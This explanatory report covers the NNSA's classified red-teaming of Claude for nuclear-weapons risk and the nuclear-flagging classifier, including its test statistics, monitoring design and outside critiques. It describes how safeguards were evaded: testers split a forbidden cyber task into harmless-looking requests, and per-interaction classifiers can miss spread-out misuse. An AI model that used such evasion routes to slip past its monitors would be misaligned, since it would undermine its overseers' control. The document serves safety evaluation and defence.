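# Anthropic and the NNSA: nuclear-risk testing of Claude and the nuclear classifier

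## Classified testing of Claude, 2024 to early 2025

In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of US nuclear weapons, began testing whether Claude, an AI model from the San Francisco company Anthropic, could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The tests ran on a Top Secret computer system and their results remain secret, but they led to a classifier (an AI system that sorts content into categories) that flags conversations about developing nuclear weapons. Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025 and offered the approach to other AI companies. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US government put the collaboration in question.

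The NNSA is a semi-autonomous part of the US Department of Energy (DOE). It maintains the nuclear stockpile, oversees the laboratories that design the warheads, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, and works to keep nuclear weapons and materials from terrorists and from states that don't have them. Testing Claude is part of this nonproliferation work.

### Why Anthropic could not test alone

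The physics behind a power reactor also underlies a bomb, and much of it is in textbooks, so an AI model trained on textbooks will discuss it fluently. It is hard to tell when those answers would really help someone build a weapon. A confident answer about weapon design might be undergraduate physics, nonsense, or a correct account of something the government has protected for decades, and a grader who doesn't know the secret may be unable to tell which. A grader who does know it can't tell an Anthropic employee without a security clearance that an answer was right, because that would reveal the secret. Anthropic summarized this problem when it announced the classifier in August 2025, writing that weapons information is so sensitive that a private firm has trouble evaluating the risks by itself.

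The law adds to the difficulty. Officials have to decide to classify most government secrets, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes nuclear weapons information Restricted Data from the moment it exists, as Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine, and it applies whether the information comes from a weapons laboratory, a private firm or a student using a library. Passing on Restricted Data is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

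The government has applied the doctrine even to people with no access to secrets. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public sources. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Three years later the writer Howard Morland, who had interviewed scientists and DOE employees, wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The DOE sued. The government accepted that the science was in the public domain but argued that the article was dangerous because it set out concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction against publication.

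Much like Morland, a language model assembles scattered public material into an orderly answer. Zhang and Henderson conclude that an output with instructions for a bomb may well communicate Restricted Data, even if all the underlying information was public. They also suggest that a developer's own warnings could be used against it in court as evidence that it had reason to expect harm. Their example is Anthropic, which wrote in October 2024 that frontier models had come substantially closer to posing real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

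This reasoning is an analogy from one preliminary ruling that binds no other court, so it is much less settled than the statute. It still gives an AI company a practical reason not to write its own nuclear exam, because the exam would need an answer key, and an accurate one could itself be Restricted Data.

Anthropic can check for itself, without a security clearance, whether Claude is willing to help someone acquire nuclear weapons, but judging whether that help would work requires clearance. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) describes willingness tests on Claude Opus 4.1. In these simulated conversations, one AI model tried to draw others into extreme misconduct, including helping with the acquisition of nuclear weapons.

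### How the tests worked

Red teaming means testing a system by having experts try to make it fail or do harm. Anthropic could organize this in the ordinary way for biological weapons. Before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days probing the model in long conversations and then wrote a detailed report on the risks. Anthropic described the exercise in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the report it published alongside the models on their abilities and safety testing.

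Anthropic placed a version of Claude in a Top Secret cloud so that NNSA staff could question it and judge its answers inside a classified system. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business and already a partner of Anthropic, runs this separate cloud for government work, and the DOE was a user. The questions probably needed as much protection as the answers, since a reader could learn from them which steps NNSA specialists consider hard. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which made the testing public in November 2024, reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, in a Top Secret environment.

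In the February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that the NNSA shares only "high-level metrics and guidance" with the company, to protect sensitive nuclear information. Developers usually learn from red teaming by reading the conversations in which their model failed and training against them. Anthropic presumably could not do that here and had to work from summary figures and advice. It received more information after about a year of testing, when the NNSA gave it a list of nuclear risk indicators at a classification level that its staff could see.

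The first model on the system was Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle-sized model in a family Anthropic released in March 2024, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June. The pilot was due to run through February 2025. Axios first reported this as an extension, then corrected the story. Work on later models continued after the pilot, but in its system cards of February and May 2025, Anthropic described only a continuing partnership to evaluate "our AI models", without saying which ones the NNSA had tested.

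The timing shows that a model did not have to pass the pilot before release. When Axios reported on the program, the public had been using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for five months, and the NNSA's work on it had three months left.

Axios's report and the system cards also leave unclear whether the NNSA tested the ordinary Claude or a version without safeguards. A test of the ordinary model shows what a member of the public could get from it by asking or with some trickery, while a test without safeguards shows what it could provide if its refusals failed. The two results could differ because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests, and refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, from June 2024, discusses this problem in the company's own CBRN tests, where researchers used internal techniques to get answers despite the refusals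 and estimate how a version without that training would perform.

### February or April 2024?

Anthropic has given two dates for the start of its partnership with the NNSA. In its August 2025 announcement, it wrote that the partnership began "last April". This must mean April 2024, because a full year of red teaming followed before the two sides turned to safeguards, and Axios had already reported the April date in November 2024. But in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic dated the "formal partnership" to February 2024, and it repeated that date in the May 2025 card. Fast Company also reported that the work went back to at least that February.

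Most likely, Anthropic and the NNSA made their agreement in February, and NNSA staff began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April, once the model had been released and was running on the classified system. Axios's wording fits this, because it dates the red teaming of that model to April. Anthropic's announcement fits less well, because it gives April as the month the two "partnered". The system cards are more formal and agree with each other, so February is the better date for the partnership and April for the testing.

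### The disclosure of November 2024

Anthropic told Axios about the testing in mid-November 2024, some seven months after it began. The company named the agency, the two models, the April start and the planned end, and said that Amazon had helped prepare Claude for government use. It withheld the findings, saying the testing was too sensitive. The Axios report therefore didn't include whether Claude had ever given a dangerous answer when government specialists questioned it about nuclear weapons. It also left out how many people took part and what the NNSA would have counted as a bad result.

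Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests. Because the NNSA passed so little back, Anthropic may have had little to share beyond how to get a commercial model onto a classified system and agree on who may see what.

Anthropic and the NNSA both supplied statements, neither of which indicated how Claude had performed. Marina Favaro, who led national security policy at Anthropic, said that industry leads in building frontier models, while the government "has unique expertise needed to evaluate AI systems" for some national security risks, and that the work would help developers build stronger safeguards. Wendin Smith, an associate administrator at the NNSA and the deputy undersecretary for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, called the agency's expertise "uniquely situated to support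 this type of evaluation" and spoke of a "national security imperative" to test whether AI can generate outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. Including radiological risks extended the tests beyond nuclear bomb design to weapons such as a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives and is far easier to make than a nuclear warhead.

In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum that called on the DOE and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. The NNSA's pilot with Claude had begun six months earlier. In August 2024, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI had also signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that was to test their models for national security risks before release.

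Showing that Claude could run in a Top Secret environment was useful for Anthropic's business as well as for safety. A week before the disclosure, the company had announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services and the data company Palantir to supply Claude to US intelligence agencies. Axios described AI companies as racing for government contracts.

Donald Trump had just won the presidential election, and Axios said it was unclear whether such testing partnerships would survive the transition, partly because of Elon Musk, who was then close to Trump. Musk had helped found OpenAI out of fear for humanity's future and had recently backed a failed California bill to tighten safety controls on large models, but he was also promoting a rival AI company, xAI, whose model had an "anything goes" approach.

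### What Anthropic's system cards disclose

The partnership survived the change of administration, at least at first. Anthropic published the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card in February 2025, a month after Trump took office, and the card described the NNSA's work in the present tense.

This was a change from the year before, when the safety sections of two Anthropic documents left out the NNSA even though its staff were already questioning Claude. The June 2024 addendum on Claude 3.5 Sonnet credited two outside testers, the UK's AI Safety Institute and the research organization METR. The *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, which covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, added the US AI Safety Institute. Both safety sections discuss CBRN risk as a single subject, so someone who read them at the time could easily have assumed that Anthropic's own CBRN tests covered nuclear weapons.

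Anthropic corrected that impression in the February 2025 card, stating that it runs no internal evaluations for nuclear and radiological risk, leaves them to the NNSA and does not publish the results. The corresponding paragraph in the May 2025 card is almost identical.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It requires a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a CBRN weapon. To assess the nuclear part of that risk, Anthropic has only the NNSA's summary, which is not public.

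The same May 2025 card gives much more detail on biology. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 would mean significant additional risk. It found the result close enough to apply the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The company keeps some of its CBRN thresholds and results secret, but outsiders can at least dispute these. The card has only one paragraph on nuclear weapons and gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude Opus 4 was any better at the subject than earlier models.

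Anthropic ran no new pre-release evaluations with government partners for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, because it considered the model a small step up from Claude Opus 4. It relied on the earlier assessments instead. For Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the system card's section on third-party assessments listed two government bodies as pre-release testers: the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That section did not list the NNSA, though the card still had a separate section on radiological and nuclear risks.

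In its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic named one use for the classified results, writing that they fed into the "co-development of targeted safety measures". It announced the nuclear classifier six months later. Anthropic also wrote in the card that its evaluations suggested the model performed better in every risk domain, including giving some real help on CBRN tasks, and that it was speeding up its work on classifiers and monitoring.

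## How the nuclear classifier was built and tested, 2025

By the spring of 2025, NNSA staff had spent a year questioning Claude inside a classified system and had a good idea of what a worrying nuclear conversation looks like. Anthropic, which had millions of users, had much less of that expertise. To build a classifier together, they had to put some of the NNSA's knowledge into a commercial product without revealing classified information.

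### The risk indicators

The NNSA based its list of nuclear risk indicators on its red teaming. The indicators are topics and technical details that suggest a conversation is about weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic explained the list's purpose in its August 2025 announcement but gave no examples of the indicators.

The NNSA could probably write such a list without revealing its most sensitive material, because recognizing a dangerous question takes less knowledge than answering it. A customs officer can hold back a shipment of machine parts without knowing how to build the machine. A classifier that works this way also doesn't need the secret answer key, because it only has to recognize what a conversation is about, not judge whether Claude's reply was correct.

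Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that can identify concerning queries in real time. The company compared it to an email spam filter. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), which Anthropic published nine days before the announcement, explains that the company's classifiers are Claude models that its engineers have either prompted or fine-tuned. Prompting means giving the model written instructions, which for the nuclear classifier would presumably include the indicators. Fine-tuning means training it further on examples. Anthropic hasn't said which method it used for the nuclear classifier. It says its classifiers in general must process trillions of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, without using too much computing power or interfering with harmless conversations.

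### Testing without real conversations

Testing the classifier against real conversations that experts had sorted into concerning and benign would have meant showing users' conversations to a nuclear weapons agency. The NNSA also couldn't simply give Anthropic its red-teaming material. Anthropic described these limits on sharing, rather than the technical work, as the hardest part of the project.

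Anthropic and the NNSA tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, which are test conversations written for the purpose. The NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number at more than 300. Anthropic knew which label each prompt should get. It ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then used the agency's feedback to refine the classifier, and the two repeated the cycle.

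This let the NNSA check the classifier's work without reading anything real users had written, and let Anthropic find out whether a label was right without learning the classified reasons. With each correction, Anthropic still learns a little more about where the government draws the line, but a transcript would reveal much more.

The NNSA's expertise shaped both the classifier's indicators and the example prompts used to test it, which weakened the test. It mostly measured whether the classifier recognized what the NNSA and Anthropic had already thought of. Questions from someone who took an unusual approach or disguised their purpose might look quite different from those prompts.

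It is also unclear whether Anthropic wrote new prompts for each round. If it reused the old ones, the final score might overstate how well the classifier handles prompts it wasn't tuned on. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. That is normal if the two sets are separate, but it inflates the results if they overlap.

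### What the test figures imply

In this preliminary testing, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts about nuclear weapons (its detection rate) and none of the benign ones. It labeled the other 5.2% of concerning prompts benign. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios at first reported the 5.2% as harmless conversations labeled harmful, and later corrected the story.

Anthropic didn't publish the make-up of the test set, but it can be roughly inferred from the published percentages. The classifier flagged no benign prompts, so its only errors were concerning prompts that it missed. These made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones, so about 73% of the prompts must have been concerning (0.038 / 0.052). In a set of 300, that would be about 219 concerning prompts, 11 of them missed, and 81 benign ones. A set of 316 prompts, with 231 concerning and 12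 of those missed, fits the percentages slightly better and is consistent with FedScoop's figure of "more than 300".

This makes the 96% accuracy figure, which most of the press coverage used, less informative than it seems. Accuracy depends on the mix of cases, and a classifier that flagged every prompt in this set would have scored 73%. The detection rate is a better guide, though it is only an estimate based on 219 prompts. If the concerning prompts were a fair sample of real ones, the true rate could plausibly be from about 91% to 97%.

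The absence of false positives is even weaker evidence. The classifier flagged none of the 81 benign prompts, which Anthropic took to suggest that it would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. But the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3.7% at 95% confidence, or one harmless nuclear conversation in 27. This upper limit comes from the statistical rule of three, which divides three by the number of error-free cases, and it assumes that the benign prompts resembled what people really ask Claude.

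### Why rarity matters

A false positive rate of even one or two percent matters because concerning conversations are almost certainly uncommon. Anthropic itself called nuclear conversations on AI systems rare but high-stakes. Suppose people have 1,000,000 conversations with Claude on nuclear topics, and 100 of them are concerning. With the detection rate from the test and a false positive rate of 1%, which is well within what the test allows, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning conversations but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

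| | Test set of 300 (estimated) | Invented traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning conversations | 219 | 100 |
| Caught | 208 | 95 |
| Missed | 11 | 5 |
| Benign conversations | 81 | 999,900 |
| Falsely flagged | 0 | about 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 100% | about 1% |

About 99 in 100 of these flags would be on conversations with harmless users, such as students, engineers or worried newspaper readers. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.01%. By the same rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low would take about 30,000 benign test prompts without a single error. The figures in this example are invented, and the real proportion of concerning conversations might be higher or lower. But a test with some 80 benign prompts can't show whether a classifier would overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms.

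### On real traffic

Anthropic deployed the classifier on a percentage of Claude traffic as an experimental addition to its safeguards. It reported that the classifier performed well, even though real conversations were more complex and surprising than the synthetic ones. It didn't publish the percentage, the number of flags or how many flags were correct, so the only public evidence of the classifier's performance in real use is this general assurance and two incidents.

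In one of them, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news, after events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons. Anthropic didn't name the events, but it most likely meant the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. If so, the classifier was probably running within a few months of the start of the joint work.

Anthropic found that a later step, hierarchical summarization, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. Its safeguards researchers had developed the technique to detect misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described it in February 2025. A language model first condenses each interaction into a summary of a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted and what happened. The model then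 reads many of these summaries together, usually from a single user, and reports on the overall pattern, citing particular interactions so that a human reviewer can check them. Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm.

Those tests concerned computer use, but Sumers and colleagues were already extending the technique to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The technique would help with questions about the news, because asking how close a country is to having a bomb may look suspicious alone but ordinary among ten other questions about airstrikes and oil prices.

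The Middle East incident shows that the classifier produces some false positives on real traffic, regardless of the synthetic test's results. It is also decent evidence that the second step can correct at least one type of error, but it doesn't show how many false flags the step removes. In the invented example above, the step would have to clear 99% of them just to leave reviewers with about as many false cases as real ones. As Anthropic described it, the step looked at conversations the classifier had already flagged, so it wouldn't recover those the classifier had missed.

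In the other incident, the nuclear classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who were running routine tests and didn't know it had been deployed. The testers couldn't adjust their behavior to the classifier, so the test was fair in that respect, and it confirms that the system worked outside the synthetic test set. But Anthropic didn't report how many of their prompts got through, and red teamers writing openly alarming requests are easier to catch than someone trying to stay hidden. Anthropic offered this as its example of a true positive and described no case in which the classifier had caught someone actually seeking a weapon.

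The nuclear classifier's test figures come from individual synthetic exchanges. Sumers and colleagues note that classifiers that judge one interaction at a time can miss harm that appears only when the interactions are viewed together, and a careful person might never send an alarming request.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the outside company Trajectory Labs later spent about 74 hours trying to get around Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and reported 11 possible breaks. In 10 of them, the testers had split a forbidden task into smaller requests that each looked defensive or educational. Only four of those sessions ended in a working attack, and each also needed help from a weaker AI model. Anthropic hasn't published a comparable test of the nuclear classifier.

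### Flagging and blocking

Several press reports gave the impression that the classifier stops Claude from answering. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reported that it can block concerning conversations, "like those about building nuclear reactors". The example is also wrong, because the NNSA designed the indicators to separate weapons work from benign talk about nuclear energy. Salem's *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (2025) also described blocking, and said it would keep users from learning how to build a dirty bomb. Anthropic's announcement mentioned only nuclear weapons, so it isn't clear that the classifier covers dirty bombs. The headline of TechRadar's *Anthropic will nuke your attempt to use AI to build a nuke* suggests that the tool stops users, but the article describes a tool that scans and flags conversations.

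Anthropic announced the classifier as a monitoring tool. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the shorter version of the announcement, presented it as a step beyond assessing the risk, toward tools "to monitor for it". Flagging a conversation marks it for further attention, possibly after Claude has already replied, while blocking keeps the reply from reaching the user.

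*Building safeguards for Claude* says that when a classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether. The company can also investigate the account, warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account. Anthropic didn't specify which of these would follow a nuclear flag. The Middle East conversations went on to a further review, which suggests that in 2025 the classifier mainly identified conversations for that review.

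Anthropic does use other classifiers to block requests. It released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 with safeguards that stop certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and acknowledged that they would still block some harmless requests as a precaution. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, lists classifiers in the previous model, Claude Fable 5, for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation (copying the model's abilities into another model) and building advanced AI, but none for nuclear weapons.

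False positives are more tolerable when a classifier monitors conversations than when it blocks them. A mistaken block stops a nuclear engineering student from finishing an assignment, while a mistaken flag takes some reviewing time and brings closer scrutiny to a private conversation, though the student may never notice. However, monitoring may come too late to keep information from the user. Preventing that depends mainly on Claude's training to refuse dangerous requests, and the classifier helps Anthropic find people who keep trying.

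Monitoring only part of the traffic also limits how many concerning conversations the classifier can catch. If it saw a random 10% of conversations, it would flag about one in ten of the concerning ones at most, even if it caught every one it saw. If it caught those it saw at the rate measured in the test, someone who had 20 separate concerning conversations would still have about an 86% chance of being flagged at least once.

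### Later evidence

As of December 2026, Anthropic doesn't appear to have published newer performance figures for the classifier. When it introduced its compliance framework for SB 53, a California AI transparency law that took effect in January 2026, the company said the framework covers radiological and nuclear threats but gave no results for the classifier. The September 2026 system card has long sections on chemical and biological risks and on cybersecurity safeguards, but no section on nuclear risks.

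That same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered operations the company had disrupted since December 2025. It sorted them into seven areas, including biological misuse and conventional weapons but not nuclear weapons. The lack of a nuclear category is only weak evidence that nobody attempted nuclear misuse, since Anthropic chose notable and novel cases and might well keep a nuclear one secret.

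Secrecy may explain the missing figures too. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body with which Anthropic planned to share its approach, has a group working on nuclear risks. On the group's page, *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the Forum warns that publications in this area can be hazardous and promises to release material only after careful expert review. A detection rate reveals much less than a list of indicators, although an adversary would learn from a low rate that the classifier is worth trying to evade.

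Anthropic's job advertisements show that it wanted to do more of this work. In an undated listing, *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)*, it sought someone to develop classifiers that can tell civilian nuclear programs from weapons development, ideally with knowledge of the NNSA's programs and the ability to work with classified information. In July 2026 the company was also hiring an enforcement analyst for radiological and nuclear harms, at a salary in the mid to upper $200,000s, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026).

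## How Anthropic presented the work and how outsiders received it, 2025

Anthropic presented the classifier as a safeguard and as evidence that AI companies and the government can manage a dangerous technology together without a law requiring it. Outside experts had doubts about the secrecy, the testing and Anthropic's motives. Nuclear security specialists who met with the AI industry in 2025 worried mostly about a risk the classifier may not cover.

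### The case for partnership

Anthropic argued in its August 2025 announcement that the government knows what makes nuclear information dangerous, that AI companies know how to build and monitor models, and that the two can voluntarily combine what they know. It called the project the first of its kind and wrote that people could repeat it in other national security fields.

The argument for combining strengths is convincing. The secrecy rules left Anthropic with no good way to check alone whether Claude's answers about nuclear weapons were right, and the NNSA had no way to put a safeguard into Claude. But the same rules make nuclear weapons an unusual case, which weakens the idea that other fields could copy the arrangement. For biological weapons, Anthropic could hire specialists from Deloitte. A partnership like this would mainly suit subjects on which the government knows important things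 that private experts don't, such as some military and intelligence methods.

Voluntary cooperation also let Anthropic choose which performance figures to publish. Either side could walk away, too, which became important in 2026.

Closer contact between AI developers and the government has support outside Anthropic. In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research. According to its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants complained that policymakers often don't understand AI models well enough to write precise rules, while AI developers often don't understand how nuclear forces operate. The policy options the FAS drew from the meeting included regular channels between the government, AI developers and the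 national laboratories, with a way to report incidents. The participants mostly discussed AI in nuclear command systems, though, so this supports closer contact more than it supports the classifier.

### The offer to other companies

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It hoped the partnership would be a "blueprint" for any developer that wanted to build similar safeguards with the NNSA. Anthropic's Marina Favaro went further and hoped for a voluntary industry standard, according to the WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan* (Gault, 2025). An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

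A company that already runs classifiers could probably add another easily. But it would presumably need the NNSA's permission to use the list of nuclear risk indicators, and it would face at least some of the limits on sharing information that Anthropic had to work around.

The Forum did publish something on the subject, but it focused on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities rather than weapons development. In the second half of 2025, it worked with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research and training organization, to bring AI developers together with nuclear security experts. The results appeared on January 30, 2026, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). The experts had pointed out that AI's nuclear risks are hard to assess without extensive nuclear expertise and access to highly classified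 information. The Forum therefore chose theft and sabotage, which people can discuss without clearances.

The Forum avoided the problem that Anthropic and the NNSA had worked to solve. It mentioned classifiers once, as one of several possible safeguards, and linked to Anthropic's account. It did not report any member using the NNSA's indicators. For future work, it proposed testing AI models without sensitive or classified information.

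As of December 2026, no other company appears to have announced that it has adopted the classifier or built one with the NNSA. Anthropic may still have kept its promise in private, because the Forum is cautious about publishing on this subject.

OpenAI would be an obvious candidate. It wrote in the system card for o1, a model it released in 2024, that it had used no classified information in its nuclear tests and that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the DOE. It has since built close ties with the DOE's weapons laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes earlier projects with OpenAI that improved AI safety and assessed o1's reasoning. OpenAI has also installed its models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that researchers from Livermore and Sandia share. The NNSA has said that using these models on a classified system contributes to the laboratories' national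 security missions. OpenAI therefore has the necessary contacts, but the work it has announced mostly helps weapons scientists use AI, and a classifier for public users would be a separate project.

Even if every Forum member adopted the classifier, a voluntary standard would leave a large gap, because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers. Case Lackner and Kara (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, the VCDNP's paper on the same workshops, that a malicious user can easily disable such a model's safeguards. The user's conversations also wouldn't pass through a classifier that runs on Anthropic's servers.

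### Stephenson wants a risk model

Most of the press coverage in August 2025 repeated Anthropic's account. Axios said the classifier could distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy probing Claude for weapons secrets, which assumes that Claude has such secrets. In October, Gault asked outside experts what they thought.

Oliver Stephenson, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, thought caution was reasonable. But he wanted Anthropic to explain the risk model behind the work, and he warned that classified work requires a lot of trust from people who can't see it.

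A risk model would set out who might misuse Claude, which step of building a weapon they would need help with, and how much difference the help would make. A student with no nuclear material, a terrorist group that has stolen some, and a government with its own enrichment plant would ask different questions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the beginnings of a risk model because it refers to people with a basic technical background, but it uses the same description for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

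Without more detail, it is hard to know whether the classifier's detection rate of about 95% is good enough. Missing one conversation in 20 would matter a great deal if a single answer could remove a weapon builder's last obstacle, but hardly at all if the builder needed Claude's help over months of conversations.

Outsiders currently have to rely on the NNSA's and Anthropic's descriptions of their own work. The two organizations could reduce that reliance without publishing the list of indicators, for example by letting specialists with security clearances who work for neither of them examine the list and the tests and publish a short verdict.

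### Khlaaf calls it security theater

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization, has a background in nuclear safety. She called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater". She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, and that the classifier is therefore moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

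She argues, roughly, that a model that has never seen secret weapons data will fail the NNSA's tests however good the prompts are, so its failure can't show that the prompts were thorough. If the NNSA then used those tests to write its risk indicators, the indicators in her view rest on weak evidence.

Khlaaf is right about the tests. If prompts draw no secrets out of Claude, the model may contain none, or the prompts may be unable to find them. The NNSA could have tested the prompts inside its classified system by giving a copy of Claude some secret documents and checking whether the same prompts drew the contents out. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has said whether it tried this.

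Whether Claude is safe is a separate question. If it has no useful weapons knowledge, it can't pass any on, which is reassuring even if the NNSA's prompts were poor. But if it has such knowledge and poor prompts failed to reveal it, a clean result would be dangerously misleading. Deciding between these possibilities requires knowing what a model can work out from public sources. Khlaaf's argument also depends on the result having been clean, and the NNSA and Anthropic have kept the result secret.

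Her conclusion about the indicators doesn't follow as easily. NNSA specialists already knew which subjects matter in weapons design and could probably have written much of the list without Claude. They may have learned from the red teaming how people phrase such questions to a chatbot and try to get around its refusals, but they could have learned some of that even from a model with no useful knowledge of weapons. They couldn't learn from a null result which subjects Claude gives real help with, so they couldn't put those first. This is a stronger reason to doubt how much the year of testing improved the list than to doubt the list itself.

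A classifier can still be useful if the model lacks the answers, because it can detect attempts to get them.

Anthropic answered that it builds safeguards for future risks. This is reasonable, because negotiating with a nuclear weapons agency over what the agency can share takes a long time, and a company that waited for a dangerous model would start too late. However, the same reply could justify almost any safeguard, and it doesn't provide the risk model Stephenson requested. If the classifier is for future models, its performance on those models matters most, and the 2025 figures can't measure that.

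### Could public physics be enough?

Someone designing a nuclear weapon doesn't necessarily need secrets. Phillips, the Princeton student, designed one without them, though nobody built it to test it. Case Lackner and Kara write that a modern weapon is probably beyond a terrorist group, but that such a group might be able to build a crude one from public information. A model that combines scattered public physics could then help the group without having been trained on classified documents, which is a gap in Khlaaf's argument.

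Khlaaf also said that language models fail at basic mathematics. That was a fair criticism of many earlier models but is now out of date. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

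Many of the problems were variations on published calculations. In one, an agent was expected to find a paper about a five-dimensional spacetime, adapt its equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically, which took one of the paper's own authors about a day. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still scored 92% without internet access, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. So the best models can now correctly apply published physics to a new case.

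The problems came from fields such as quantum field theory and cosmology, and each had a clear question and a checkable answer. Chandra and colleagues say human experts are still needed to choose the right questions and turn them into calculations. A weapons project would also require engineering, manufacturing and testing, which these problems don't measure. Khlaaf's broader concern about errors is also partly valid, because an amateur has no expert to catch a wrong answer.

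The physics results are also relevant to the gap in a voluntary standard. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model with published weights, solved 54% of the problems when it had internet access. That is well below the leaders, but high for a model whose safeguards a user can remove.

However, more knowledge doesn't necessarily mean much more risk. Case Lackner and Kara explain that the main obstacle for a terrorist group is getting nuclear material, which governments and companies mostly keep behind armed guards and fortified barriers. If public information is already enough for a crude device, a chatbot that explains it better removes only a lesser obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggested that strengthening security at nuclear sites may be more useful than concentrating on what AI models can do.

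The workshop experts thought AI would help attackers most in choosing a target and planning an attack. Regulators and courts have published more about civilian nuclear sites than most people could read and understand. A model could go through it quickly, look for weaknesses and perhaps guess what officials had blacked out. Some experts weren't sure how much the newest models add, since earlier software could also search large amounts of data.

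This is awkward for a classifier that is meant to allow discussions of nuclear energy. Someone studying a power plant's defenses might never mention a weapon, and their questions could look like ordinary ones about the plant. Anthropic may have other safeguards that would catch such a person, but its announcement does not mention theft or sabotage.

The emphasis on guarded material applies mainly to terrorists and other non-state groups. A government can produce its own material, so it might find technical help with production and design more useful. Little systematic research has examined how much language models would contribute. In VCDNP's *Revolution or Evolution* (2026), a guide for diplomats that looks five to ten years ahead, Mara Zarka writes that AI is already changing how weapons of mass destruction could spread, even though these weapons have traditionally depended on materials,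 specialized facilities and human expertise.

### Access to secrets, and to customers

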